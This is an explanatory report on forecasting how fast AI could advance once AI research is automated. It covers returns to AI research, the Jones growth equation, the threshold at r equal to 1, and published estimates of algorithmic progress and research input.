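# Forecasting the Speed of AI Takeoff: Returns to AI Research, Compute Limits and How Far the Probabilities Can Be Trusted

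## What takeoff speed means and what a sound forecast of it needs

Takeoff speed is the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) advances once AI systems can do most or all of the work of AI research. It differs from timelines, which are the dates by which AI reaches some level of ability. Two forecasters may both expect AI to automate research in 2028, yet one may think the next large step will take ten weeks and the other ten years. The question was hypothetical for decades, but it is less so now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) dates this change to the past year.

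Disputes about AI policy often stem from different expectations about takeoff speed. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe from AI already accept that human-level AI is near, but expect the world to change slowly afterwards. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead turned into a lead of centuries in weapons. The six-month lead would matter far less if AI only made research modestly faster.

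### An argument from 1965 and the gap in it

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic case for a very fast takeoff. He argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine far more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

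Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition is only implicit in Good's text. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research too. Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but better AI researchers do not guarantee acceleration if ideas get harder to find at the same time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take this objection from the economics of innovation.

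Suppose that the first generation of AI takes six months to produce the second, and that each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next three generations take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months to produce. If each takes three times as much work, they take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and progress slows even though the AI researchers keep getting faster. Which case holds depends on the returns to AI research, which forecasters have to estimate from data.

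There is some historical evidence for the second case. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required far more research labor over time because researchers used up the easier discoveries. Progress in AI could also be slowed, they add, by shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. But AI differs from farming or drug research in how fast its workforce could grow. Chan and colleagues estimate that if research were fully automated, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by as much. So Good was right that there is a loop, but his argument doesn't establish whether it speeds up or slows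 down.

### One name, several quantities

The oldest definition of takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom's categories, which the research group AI Impacts lists, are slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Most of the takeoff speeds forecasters now argue about would count as "moderate" on that scale. The definition is of little use if people can't agree when human-level AI or superintelligence has arrived, and Cotra calls both terms "very slippery".

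Forecasters have tried to replace the vague terms with specific events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures the time from the Automated Coder to AI that outdoes the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group has estimated that this period would last 1.5 years if the lab divides its computing power as usual and no regulation holds it back, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an early takeoff model in 2023, used different events. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to Astral Codex Ten's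 *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

The "1.5 years" and "three years" estimates start and end at different events, so they don't show a disagreement by a factor of two. Similarly, Cotra warns that people with the very shortest timelines tend to have a milder sort of human-level AI in mind, which makes their takeoffs look longer than they would if measured from a later starting point.

Another measure of takeoff speed is economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would normally be considered fast. The essay *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* objects to this use of "slow". The word here means smooth, and a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one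 because earlier AI systems help build later ones.

Chan and colleagues measure compression, the number of years of progress, at the recent pace, that fit into one calendar year. At a tenfold speed-up, a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. The measure depends on what counts as progress. A lab that makes its AI a hundred times cheaper to run can run a hundred times as many automated researchers of the same ability, while a lab that makes its AI smarter gets better researchers, but perhaps no more of them. Ord calls the first outcome an efficiency explosion and holds that most recent models describe this rather than an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh the two kinds of progress against each other, and they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work.

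"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Chan and colleagues use it to mean years of progress happening in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. They use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor or compute (computing power). A forecaster can reasonably think that such acceleration is likely but that infinite capabilities are impossible. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity.

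A more technical measure is the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. It has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or grown fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700. Estimates of the annual efficiency gain range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the training process the estimate covers. Threefold is a common figure for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency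 threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed outside the computer, by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last two decades, the fields will then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, self-improvement gets going only once machines also automate the physical side of making AI, so the change is more gradual and visible earlier, though it still remakes the world within years. Many skeptics expect neither,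 and think AI will make research modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating.

### The same year on three scales

In a hypothetical year, a lab's stock of chips stays fixed while its automated researchers make ten ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Factories, test rigs and supply chains work at their usual speed, so physical technology advances by one ordinary year. The readings below assume that algorithms ordinarily improve threefold a year and effective compute ordinarily grows twelvefold.

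| Quantity | Change during the year | Ordinary years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 59,000-fold | 10 |
| Effective compute | about 59,000-fold | 4.4 |
| Physical technology | an ordinary year's advance | 1 |

One forecaster could call this year an extremely fast takeoff while another could say that takeoff had not yet begun. The middle row is the least obvious. Effective compute normally gets more than half of its growth from extra hardware, but here hardware contributes none.

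People disagree about how long the first and last rows can stay apart. Believers in a fast takeoff see the low reading on physical technology as temporary. In a footnote to the same Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra adds that on this view AI's cognitive abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly throughout, while people outside the AI companies would see little change and then a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues describe how the gap could last. AI might become very good at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, but stay much weaker at broader work for which good data are scarce. They call this a narrow acceleration, and it could happen without a matching acceleration in the economy.

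The right quantity therefore depends on who will use the forecast. A lab's safety staff need a forecast of AI capability because they have to test each model before its successor arrives. Cotra's measure is more useful to a defense ministry or a battery maker.

### The inputs to AI research

Algorithms improve when people or machines have ideas and test them. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute, as distinct from the compute used for a model's final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

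Research labor is the thinking and coding that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, but automated labor could grow far more abruptly. Chan and colleagues estimate its potential size from OpenAI's capacity to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, roughly a word or part of one). On research tasks, models have used about 500,000 tokens to do work treated as equivalent to a researcher's day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate holds only if expert-quality AI costs about as much to run as today's models.

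Whether 20 million automated researchers would make progress thousands of times faster depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of how to verify limits on AI development, sets the elasticity of research pace with respect to research compute at one half. At that value, a lab that quadruples its research compute only doubles its pace, because 4 to the power of ½ is 2.

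The same arithmetic applies to labor. If a lab with 2,000 researchers gained 20 million automated ones, a ten-thousandfold increase, research would go a hundred times as fast at an elasticity of one half, but only about six times as fast at 0.2. These figures also assume that the elasticity stays constant over an enormous range, which is doubtful. An elasticity describes the effect of a small change, and the effect of extra labor may shrink as experiment compute runs short.

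### Odds, judgments and deep uncertainty

A takeoff forecast usually ends in a probability, and probabilities differ greatly in the evidence behind them. A casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel from how the wheel works and from thousands of spins, but nobody has observed even one AI takeoff. A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance to a takeoff of less than a year is stating a degree of belief based on models, patchy data and analogies. Such probabilities are still useful, because they are more precise than "it could well be fast" and a planner can calculate with them. In standard decision analysis, the planner weights the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest average.

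Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-term policy from the RAND Corporation, accept this method where there is a solid basis both for narrowing down the alternatives and for estimating their probabilities. Where that basis is missing they speak of deep uncertainty. In their definition, analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

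- the model that describes how the main driving forces shape the future;
- the probability distributions for the uncertain quantities in the model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Lempert and colleagues use climate policy as their example. Scientists might agree on a probability distribution for how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, and persuade any reasonable party to accept it. Lempert and colleagues see no prospect of similar agreement on the probability that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut emissions. They argue that asking experts does not solve the problem, because experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. Parties with something at stake will also choose the probabilities that favor the policy they already want.

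They were concerned with horizons of decades, but a takeoff may last only a year or two, which could make it easier to forecast. However, they give a radical technological innovation as an example of an event whose likelihood nobody can know. Whether takeoff meets their definition depends on how firmly the evidence supports the models and their inputs, so a forecaster can judge this only at the end of the work.

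### The forecaster's steps

1. Choose the quantity. State the unit, the events that start and stop the clock, and what happens to compute and regulation in the meantime.
2. Write a model that links research inputs to progress, and progress back to research inputs.
3. Estimate the inputs, above all the returns to AI research and how far research labor can replace experiment compute.
4. Run the model with other inputs and other structures, to find out which assumptions move the answer.
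5. Compare the result with measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI research.
6. Publish the forecast with a date and with terms clear enough for others to score it, and revise it as evidence comes in.
7. Decide whether the probability is good enough to act on, or whether a planner would do better to look for policies that hold up across many different takeoffs.

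## Writing the feedback loop as an equation

A takeoff model has to describe how research produces better algorithms and how better algorithms produce more research. For the first part, most recent models borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones disputed theories in which more research raises an economy's growth rate. Data from industrialized countries contradicted them, since growth had stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Jones argued that new ideas get harder to find, so an economy needs more and more researchers just to keep growing at the same rate.

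### From research labor to better algorithms

Applied to AI, and without the constant that sets the units, the equation is:

growth of A per unit of time = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is research labor. The two exponents describe how research runs into trouble as it expands:

- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to the amount of labor at work at one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually put it below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, an effect known as "stepping on toes". Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6, at which doubling the staff raises progress by about half. They say they know of no good evidence for the figure.
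- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises, or "fishing out". If β is 0, each doubling of A takes the same amount of work. If β is 0.5, a fixed staff needs 41 percent longer for each doubling than for the one before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is L^λ / A^β. If research labor is fixed, this rate falls as A rises. It stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so that A grows λ/β times as fast as research labor. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to AI research. If r is 2 and research labor grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency grows by about 20 percent a year.

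Another definition of r is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, count inputs cumulatively because a technology builds on all previous work on it. A lab that doubles its staff overnight doesn't immediately double the efficiency of its algorithms. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice as much input as one hundred. When a workforce grows exponentially, its cumulative work doubles as often as its size does, so both definitions give the same number.

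Neither definition depends on who does the research, so forecasters can estimate r before AI takes over the work, using the record of human researchers. Published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

### Letting AI supply the labor

Now suppose that AI does all of the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

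growth of A per unit of time = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up without outside help. If λ and β are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which means the labor that each improvement adds has to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

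The earlier example of AI generations, in which each improvement took either 1.5 times or three times as much work as the last, fits this formula. With λ at 1, r is 1.7 for the first multiplier and 0.63 for the second. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, uses the same multipliers in a toy model in which AI systems write papers that make AI systems more efficient, so more of them can run. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is a doubling of difficulty, because if each efficiency gain takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, twice as many AI authors finish it in the same time.

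The idea of closing the loop is older than Jones's equation. Ord credits it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. In the notation used here, Solomonoff set β to zero. Ord objects that faster chips have required more and more labor and capital. Ord also uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β but usually differs from it elsewhere.

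The step from "twice as efficient" to "twice as much research labor" is easy to dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that it treats more copies as a substitute for better researchers, which taken literally means that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a researcher known for OpenAI's early GPT models. The objection is weaker if the first fully automated researchers are already as good as the best people, but even then a million copies may not come up with what one better researcher would. Ord sees an error in the other direction, because a lab could also use its AI researchers to make smarter AI. It would presumably do some of both, so a model that only counts copies gives something like a lower bound.

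Another problem is that A measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Efficiency in training and in running a model need not improve together. Davidson and Houlden get around this by counting software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This lets them include smarter models as well as more efficient ones, but they have to guess how many copies a given gain in ability is worth.

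### How long each doubling takes

The growth rate A^(λ−β) changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β) each time A doubles. If growth is that many times faster, the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. Since β equals λ/r, this can be written as:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the one before = 2^(−λ(1−1/r))

Davidson and Houlden derive the same formula, but with a smaller number in place of λ to allow for the compute that experiments need. The table below sets λ to 1 and measures time in units of the initial doubling time, so the first doubling always takes one unit.

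| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 4.8 | about 25 |
| 1 | the same | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 0.04 | 3.3 |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. Estimates for pretraining commonly find that efficiency triples each year, and at that rate ten doublings would take a little over six years.

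The table shows whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the starting doubling time is a separate input. A lab with an r of 0.8 whose first doubling takes one week would finish ten doublings in about 25 weeks, while a lab with an r of 2 whose first doubling takes two months would need about 29. So an r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. In Forethought's example, with an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year, perhaps about as much as the leading systems now improve each year from better software and more and better hardware combined. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

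λ matters too, though it has no effect on the threshold once r is given. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, the ten doublings take about 15 units at an r of 0.8, 7.8 at an r of 1.2 and 5.2 at an r of 2. All of these are closer to 10 than the figures in the table, because a smaller λ makes both acceleration and deceleration gentler. A forecaster who has a good estimate of r but only a guess for λ can say which way progress will bend, but not how sharply.

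### Why small errors near 1 matter

A forecaster can usually tolerate a 10 percent error in an input, but whether the same error in r is tolerable depends on where the estimate lies and how long the loop keeps running.

Suppose that one forecaster believes r is 0.95 and another believes it is 1.05, with λ at 1. Their forecasts start out similar, with the first ten doublings taking 11.8 units of time at 0.95 and 8.7 at 1.05. But at 1.05 each doubling is about 3 percent shorter than the last, and the lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to only 31 units, so the model reaches infinity at a definite date. At 0.95 each doubling is about 4 percent longer than the last, and the model never reaches infinity. After 31 units, the lab has completed about 21 doublings, and each new one takes more than twice as long as the first. The forecasters therefore disagree about whether the model reaches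 infinity at all, not just about when. If they had disagreed over whether r was 2 or 2.1, both would have predicted that it does, after 3.4 or 3.3 units.

No real lab's software will become infinitely good, so a usable model needs a limit. Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on how good software can get and subtract a fixed amount from r at each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, r falls by 0.04 with each doubling. It reaches 1 after five doublings, and progress slows from then on.

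A ceiling also makes the threshold at r = 1 matter less. With the same 30 doublings to go, an r that started at 1.05 would drop below 1 within two doublings, and the forecast would look much like the one that started at 0.95. The two forecasts differ sharply only if r stays constant for dozens of doublings.

Human population growth accelerated for a long time. Davidson and colleagues note that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population could farm more land and also had more people to think of better ways to farm it, so output more than doubled when the population did. Growth has since slowed, as they expect of any such process once returns diminish. This case shows that r can stay above 1 for many centuries, but it is weak evidence about the value of r in AI research.

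Forecasters can't measure r precisely enough to know which side of 1 it is on. Ord warns that all these feedback loops are "exquisitely sensitive" near the borderline, while measurements of AI progress are rough and noisy. If the plausible range for r runs from a little below 1 to a little above it, more careful arithmetic won't settle the question, and a forecast should give some probability to both outcomes.

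The equation may also have the wrong form. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research brings the same number of doublings in efficiency, however far research has gone. Forethought gives some reasons to believe this. People tend to find the easier ideas first, and each idea tends to improve software by some proportion, such as a factor of two, rather than by a fixed amount. In many industries, costs also fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as they have for decades with solar panels and transistors. But those figures mostly concern production, where workers learn by doing, and they apply to research only by analogy. Forethought concedes that a mistake here could overturn its whole analysis.

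### A more general condition

The simple model takes for granted that AI does all of the research and that twice the efficiency means twice the labor. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions and replace them with quantities that researchers could in principle measure. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort. Progress then sustains its own acceleration if:

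return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is again λ/β, but for research effort as a whole rather than labor alone. If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. People would most like to know the return when progress starts to accelerate, but this shortcut stops working then.

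The response of research effort to AI capability is the percentage by which a lab's effective research effort rises when its AI becomes one percent more capable. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody understands well how AI abilities turn into research. A better coding model may add a lot of effort at a lab where programming is the main bottleneck. It will add much less where researchers are waiting for chips to run experiments, or where only a few senior researchers can judge which experiments are worth running.

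The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become one percent more efficient and training compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from how capability has risen with training compute, assuming that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute. They think it is the best measured of the three, but they also cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a lab that had stopped adding compute would gain less from better algorithms than the estimate implies.

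The three numbers multiply because each step affects the next. Suppose that algorithms become 10 percent more efficient, that this makes the AI 5 percent more capable, and that the better AI raises research effort by 8 percent. The response of capability is 0.5 and the response of effort is 1.6, which multiply to 0.8. If the return to research is 1.2, the product of all three is 0.96, which is below 1, so progress slows down. In the simple model, a 10 percent gain in efficiency always raises research effort by 10 percent, so the same return of 1.2 would mean acceleration.

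This condition does not depend on how capability is measured, which is useful because there is no agreed scale. If a new scale doubled every measured proportional gain in capability, the response of capability to efficiency would double, the response of effort to capability would halve, and their product would stay the same.

It matters what each author includes in r. Davidson and Houlden have already reduced their r because labor is only one input to research, so for them acceleration still begins at 1. A forecaster who used their figure as the return to research, then multiplied it by a low response of effort because experiments need compute, would count the same limit twice.

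### Why full automation is not enough

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish that this condition holds. Full automation probably makes research effort respond more strongly to AI capability, because no task has to wait for a human, but it does not change the return to research. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, a lab run entirely by AI will slow down just as a lab with a fixed human staff would, though from a much higher starting speed. Progress will also slow if new algorithms add little to capability without larger training runs, or if smarter AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for results.

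The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion about the whole economy in their review of research on growth under advanced AI. Automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically. They find that automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

Full automation is not necessary either, because the condition sets no limit on how many people still work at the lab. If AI does most of the work, and a more capable AI greatly raises the output of the people who remain, the product could pass 1 while humans still set the direction. A forecaster who assumes that the acceleration starts at full automation could then miss its beginning.

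AI progress could still accelerate overall if the product were below 1, because the condition holds compute fixed. Revenue from AI can pay for more chips and more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this economic loop along with loops between different fields of research, and find that growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns. But the economic loop is slower than a software-only loop because it depends on investors, factories and power plants.

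Finally, the three numbers can change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which the product rises above 1 for a while and then falls back. One reason is that some kinds of improvement run out. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code could only double the speed. AI might make many such gains in a few months, and a forecaster who measured the product then would find a value above 1 that did not last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the product has been below 1 so far but is rising.

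## Estimating the returns to AI research

To estimate r from the record of human researchers, forecasters divide the rate at which a field's algorithms improved by the rate at which its research input grew. Both rates are hard to get because AI companies publish little about their research input, and analysts have to infer algorithmic efficiency from other data.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

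If the research input to AI and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, each doubles about 1.58 times a year. One doubling of input then brings one doubling of efficiency, so r is 1. If input still triples but efficiency grows tenfold a year, efficiency doubles about 3.32 times a year, and r is 3.32 ÷ 1.58, or about 2.1.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both grow threefold, which makes r exactly 1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives tenfold growth in efficiency as its best guess in the February 2026 article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With the same threefold growth in research input, that makes r about 2.1. In a fully automated lab with λ at 1, efficiency would double at a constant pace if r were 1, but each doubling would take about 30 percent less time than the last if r were 2.1.

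Dividing the growth rates gives r only when progress is steady, because only then does the growth of research input exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Economists call this a balanced growth path.

Away from that path, the ratio can be badly wrong. If the same ten researchers work on a problem for ten years, their algorithms keep improving, though more and more slowly, while their number doesn't grow. Dividing that improvement by zero growth in input gives an infinite r, however poor their returns are. In general, the ratio is too high when progress is slowing and too low when it is speeding up.

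*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. It measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day on its testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the ratio of the growth rates puts r at 2.4. Fitting the whole equation to 255 measurements of efficiency gave an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The two estimates are on opposite sides of 1. The fitted values of λ and β (0.39 and 0.48) imply that Stockfish's rate of improvement was falling by roughly 15 percent a year, so the ratio was not a valid estimate of r.

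AI labs may no longer be on a steady path either. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They still assume research input triples each year, partly because their efficiency figure dates from 2024, before this jump.

### Estimates from other fields

The best-known estimate for a whole economy comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They used total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. In the United States, it grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 percent a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a somewhat different method, with λ set to 1, and got about 0.32. At 0.32, doubling research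 effort raises productivity by about 25 percent.

Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed these data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that the measure of research input had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Bloom and colleagues had roughly estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. That estimate and productivity rose so closely together that 66 years of data are about as informative about λ and β separately as three unrelated observations would be. Most people would accept that research raises productivity, but it is much less clear whether this series measures the relevant research.

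Erdil and colleagues had even less data for four fields of software. For each field they knew only the average rate of efficiency growth, and they measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. One growth rate isn't enough to solve an equation with several unknowns, so they started from a wide range of values for r, with 90 percent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and used the data to narrow it.

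| Field | Period | Simple ratio | Estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 90% interval 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 90% interval 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 90% interval 1.3–6.9 |
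| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 90% interval 0.2–3.1 |

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and it is more efficient when it needs fewer trials. Logic solvers check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

The central estimates for all four of these software fields are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers excludes 1, and the data behind it are especially thin. For that estimate, Erdil and colleagues combined an earlier paper's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. For vision, the central value for λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, although economists expect researchers to get in one another's way. The interval for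 λ runs from 0.3 to 6, so the data constrain r to some extent but constrain its two parts very little.

These estimates are from 2024, and none covers language models. Epoch AI describes later estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models as very uncertain and straddling 1.

In 2025, Forethought considered many kinds of algorithms, not just those used in AI. The median improvement on large problems was 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt", and rightly, since the numbers of programmers and graduates don't measure the research that went into those algorithms.

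Forethought also cites estimates of about 7 for computer hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though both may be somewhat too high. Even at these values, hardware progress did not accelerate on its own, because people did the research and faster chips didn't produce more researchers.

### How fast algorithms improve

The most widely used growth rate for the algorithmic efficiency of language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The common figure of threefold a year comes from this estimate.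 If research input tripled every year, the ends of the interval would give an r of 1.5 and 0.54.

Other methods give very different results. The simplest is to choose a level of capability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and fit a trend line to them. There are often only a few such models, and Epoch AI notes that some trend lines imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Even without such outliers, the error bars on published estimates for pretraining run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

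*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the line-drawing method to recent models and weights the capability levels by judgment. At sixtyfold a year, the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability would halve every two months. Catching up may be easier than reaching a new level, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, so progress at the frontier could be much slower.

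Forethought settled on a doubling time of about 6 months, or fourfold growth a year. This lies between the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found for training and the roughly 4 months it has taken for the cost of running a model of fixed quality to halve. The 4-month figure reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software.

The table converts these estimates into values of r, on the assumption that research input triples every year.

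| Source | What the estimate covers | Growth a year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.95 |
| Forethought | training and running models | 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | all training, including better data | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| MIRI | catching up to existing capabilities | 60-fold | 3.7 |

Epoch AI's 80 percent range, from twofold to fiftyfold, corresponds to an r between 0.6 and 3.6. Some of the spread arises because the higher figures include more kinds of improvement. That doesn't explain all of it, because another estimate for all of training, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is only 3.5-fold.

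Estimates can also agree without confirming one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures: the 8-month halving time; about fourfold a year, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and about threefold a year, from a study. But Amodei's figure is a guess, and the study derived its figure from the prices of open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, rather than measuring training compute directly.

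Case studies make at least a few-fold improvement a year plausible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold gain a year. All of these figures describe progress made while training runs were growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains are much larger at large scales than at small ones.

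### How fast research input grows

The denominator gets less attention than the numerator, but an error in it matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers by weighting each input's growth rate by its share of research spending. They reason that a lab trying to get the most research for its money will shift spending until an extra dollar adds the same amount of research whichever input it goes to. Each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input.

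There are published figures for some of the quantities needed to estimate r. Total staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If staff doubles every year and has a weight of one third, with chips making up the rest, research input grows about 2.8-fold. If efficiency grows threefold, r is then 1.07. If staff triples instead, research input grows 3.2-fold and r is 0.95. So the uncertainty about staff growth alone is enough to put r on either side of the threshold of 1.

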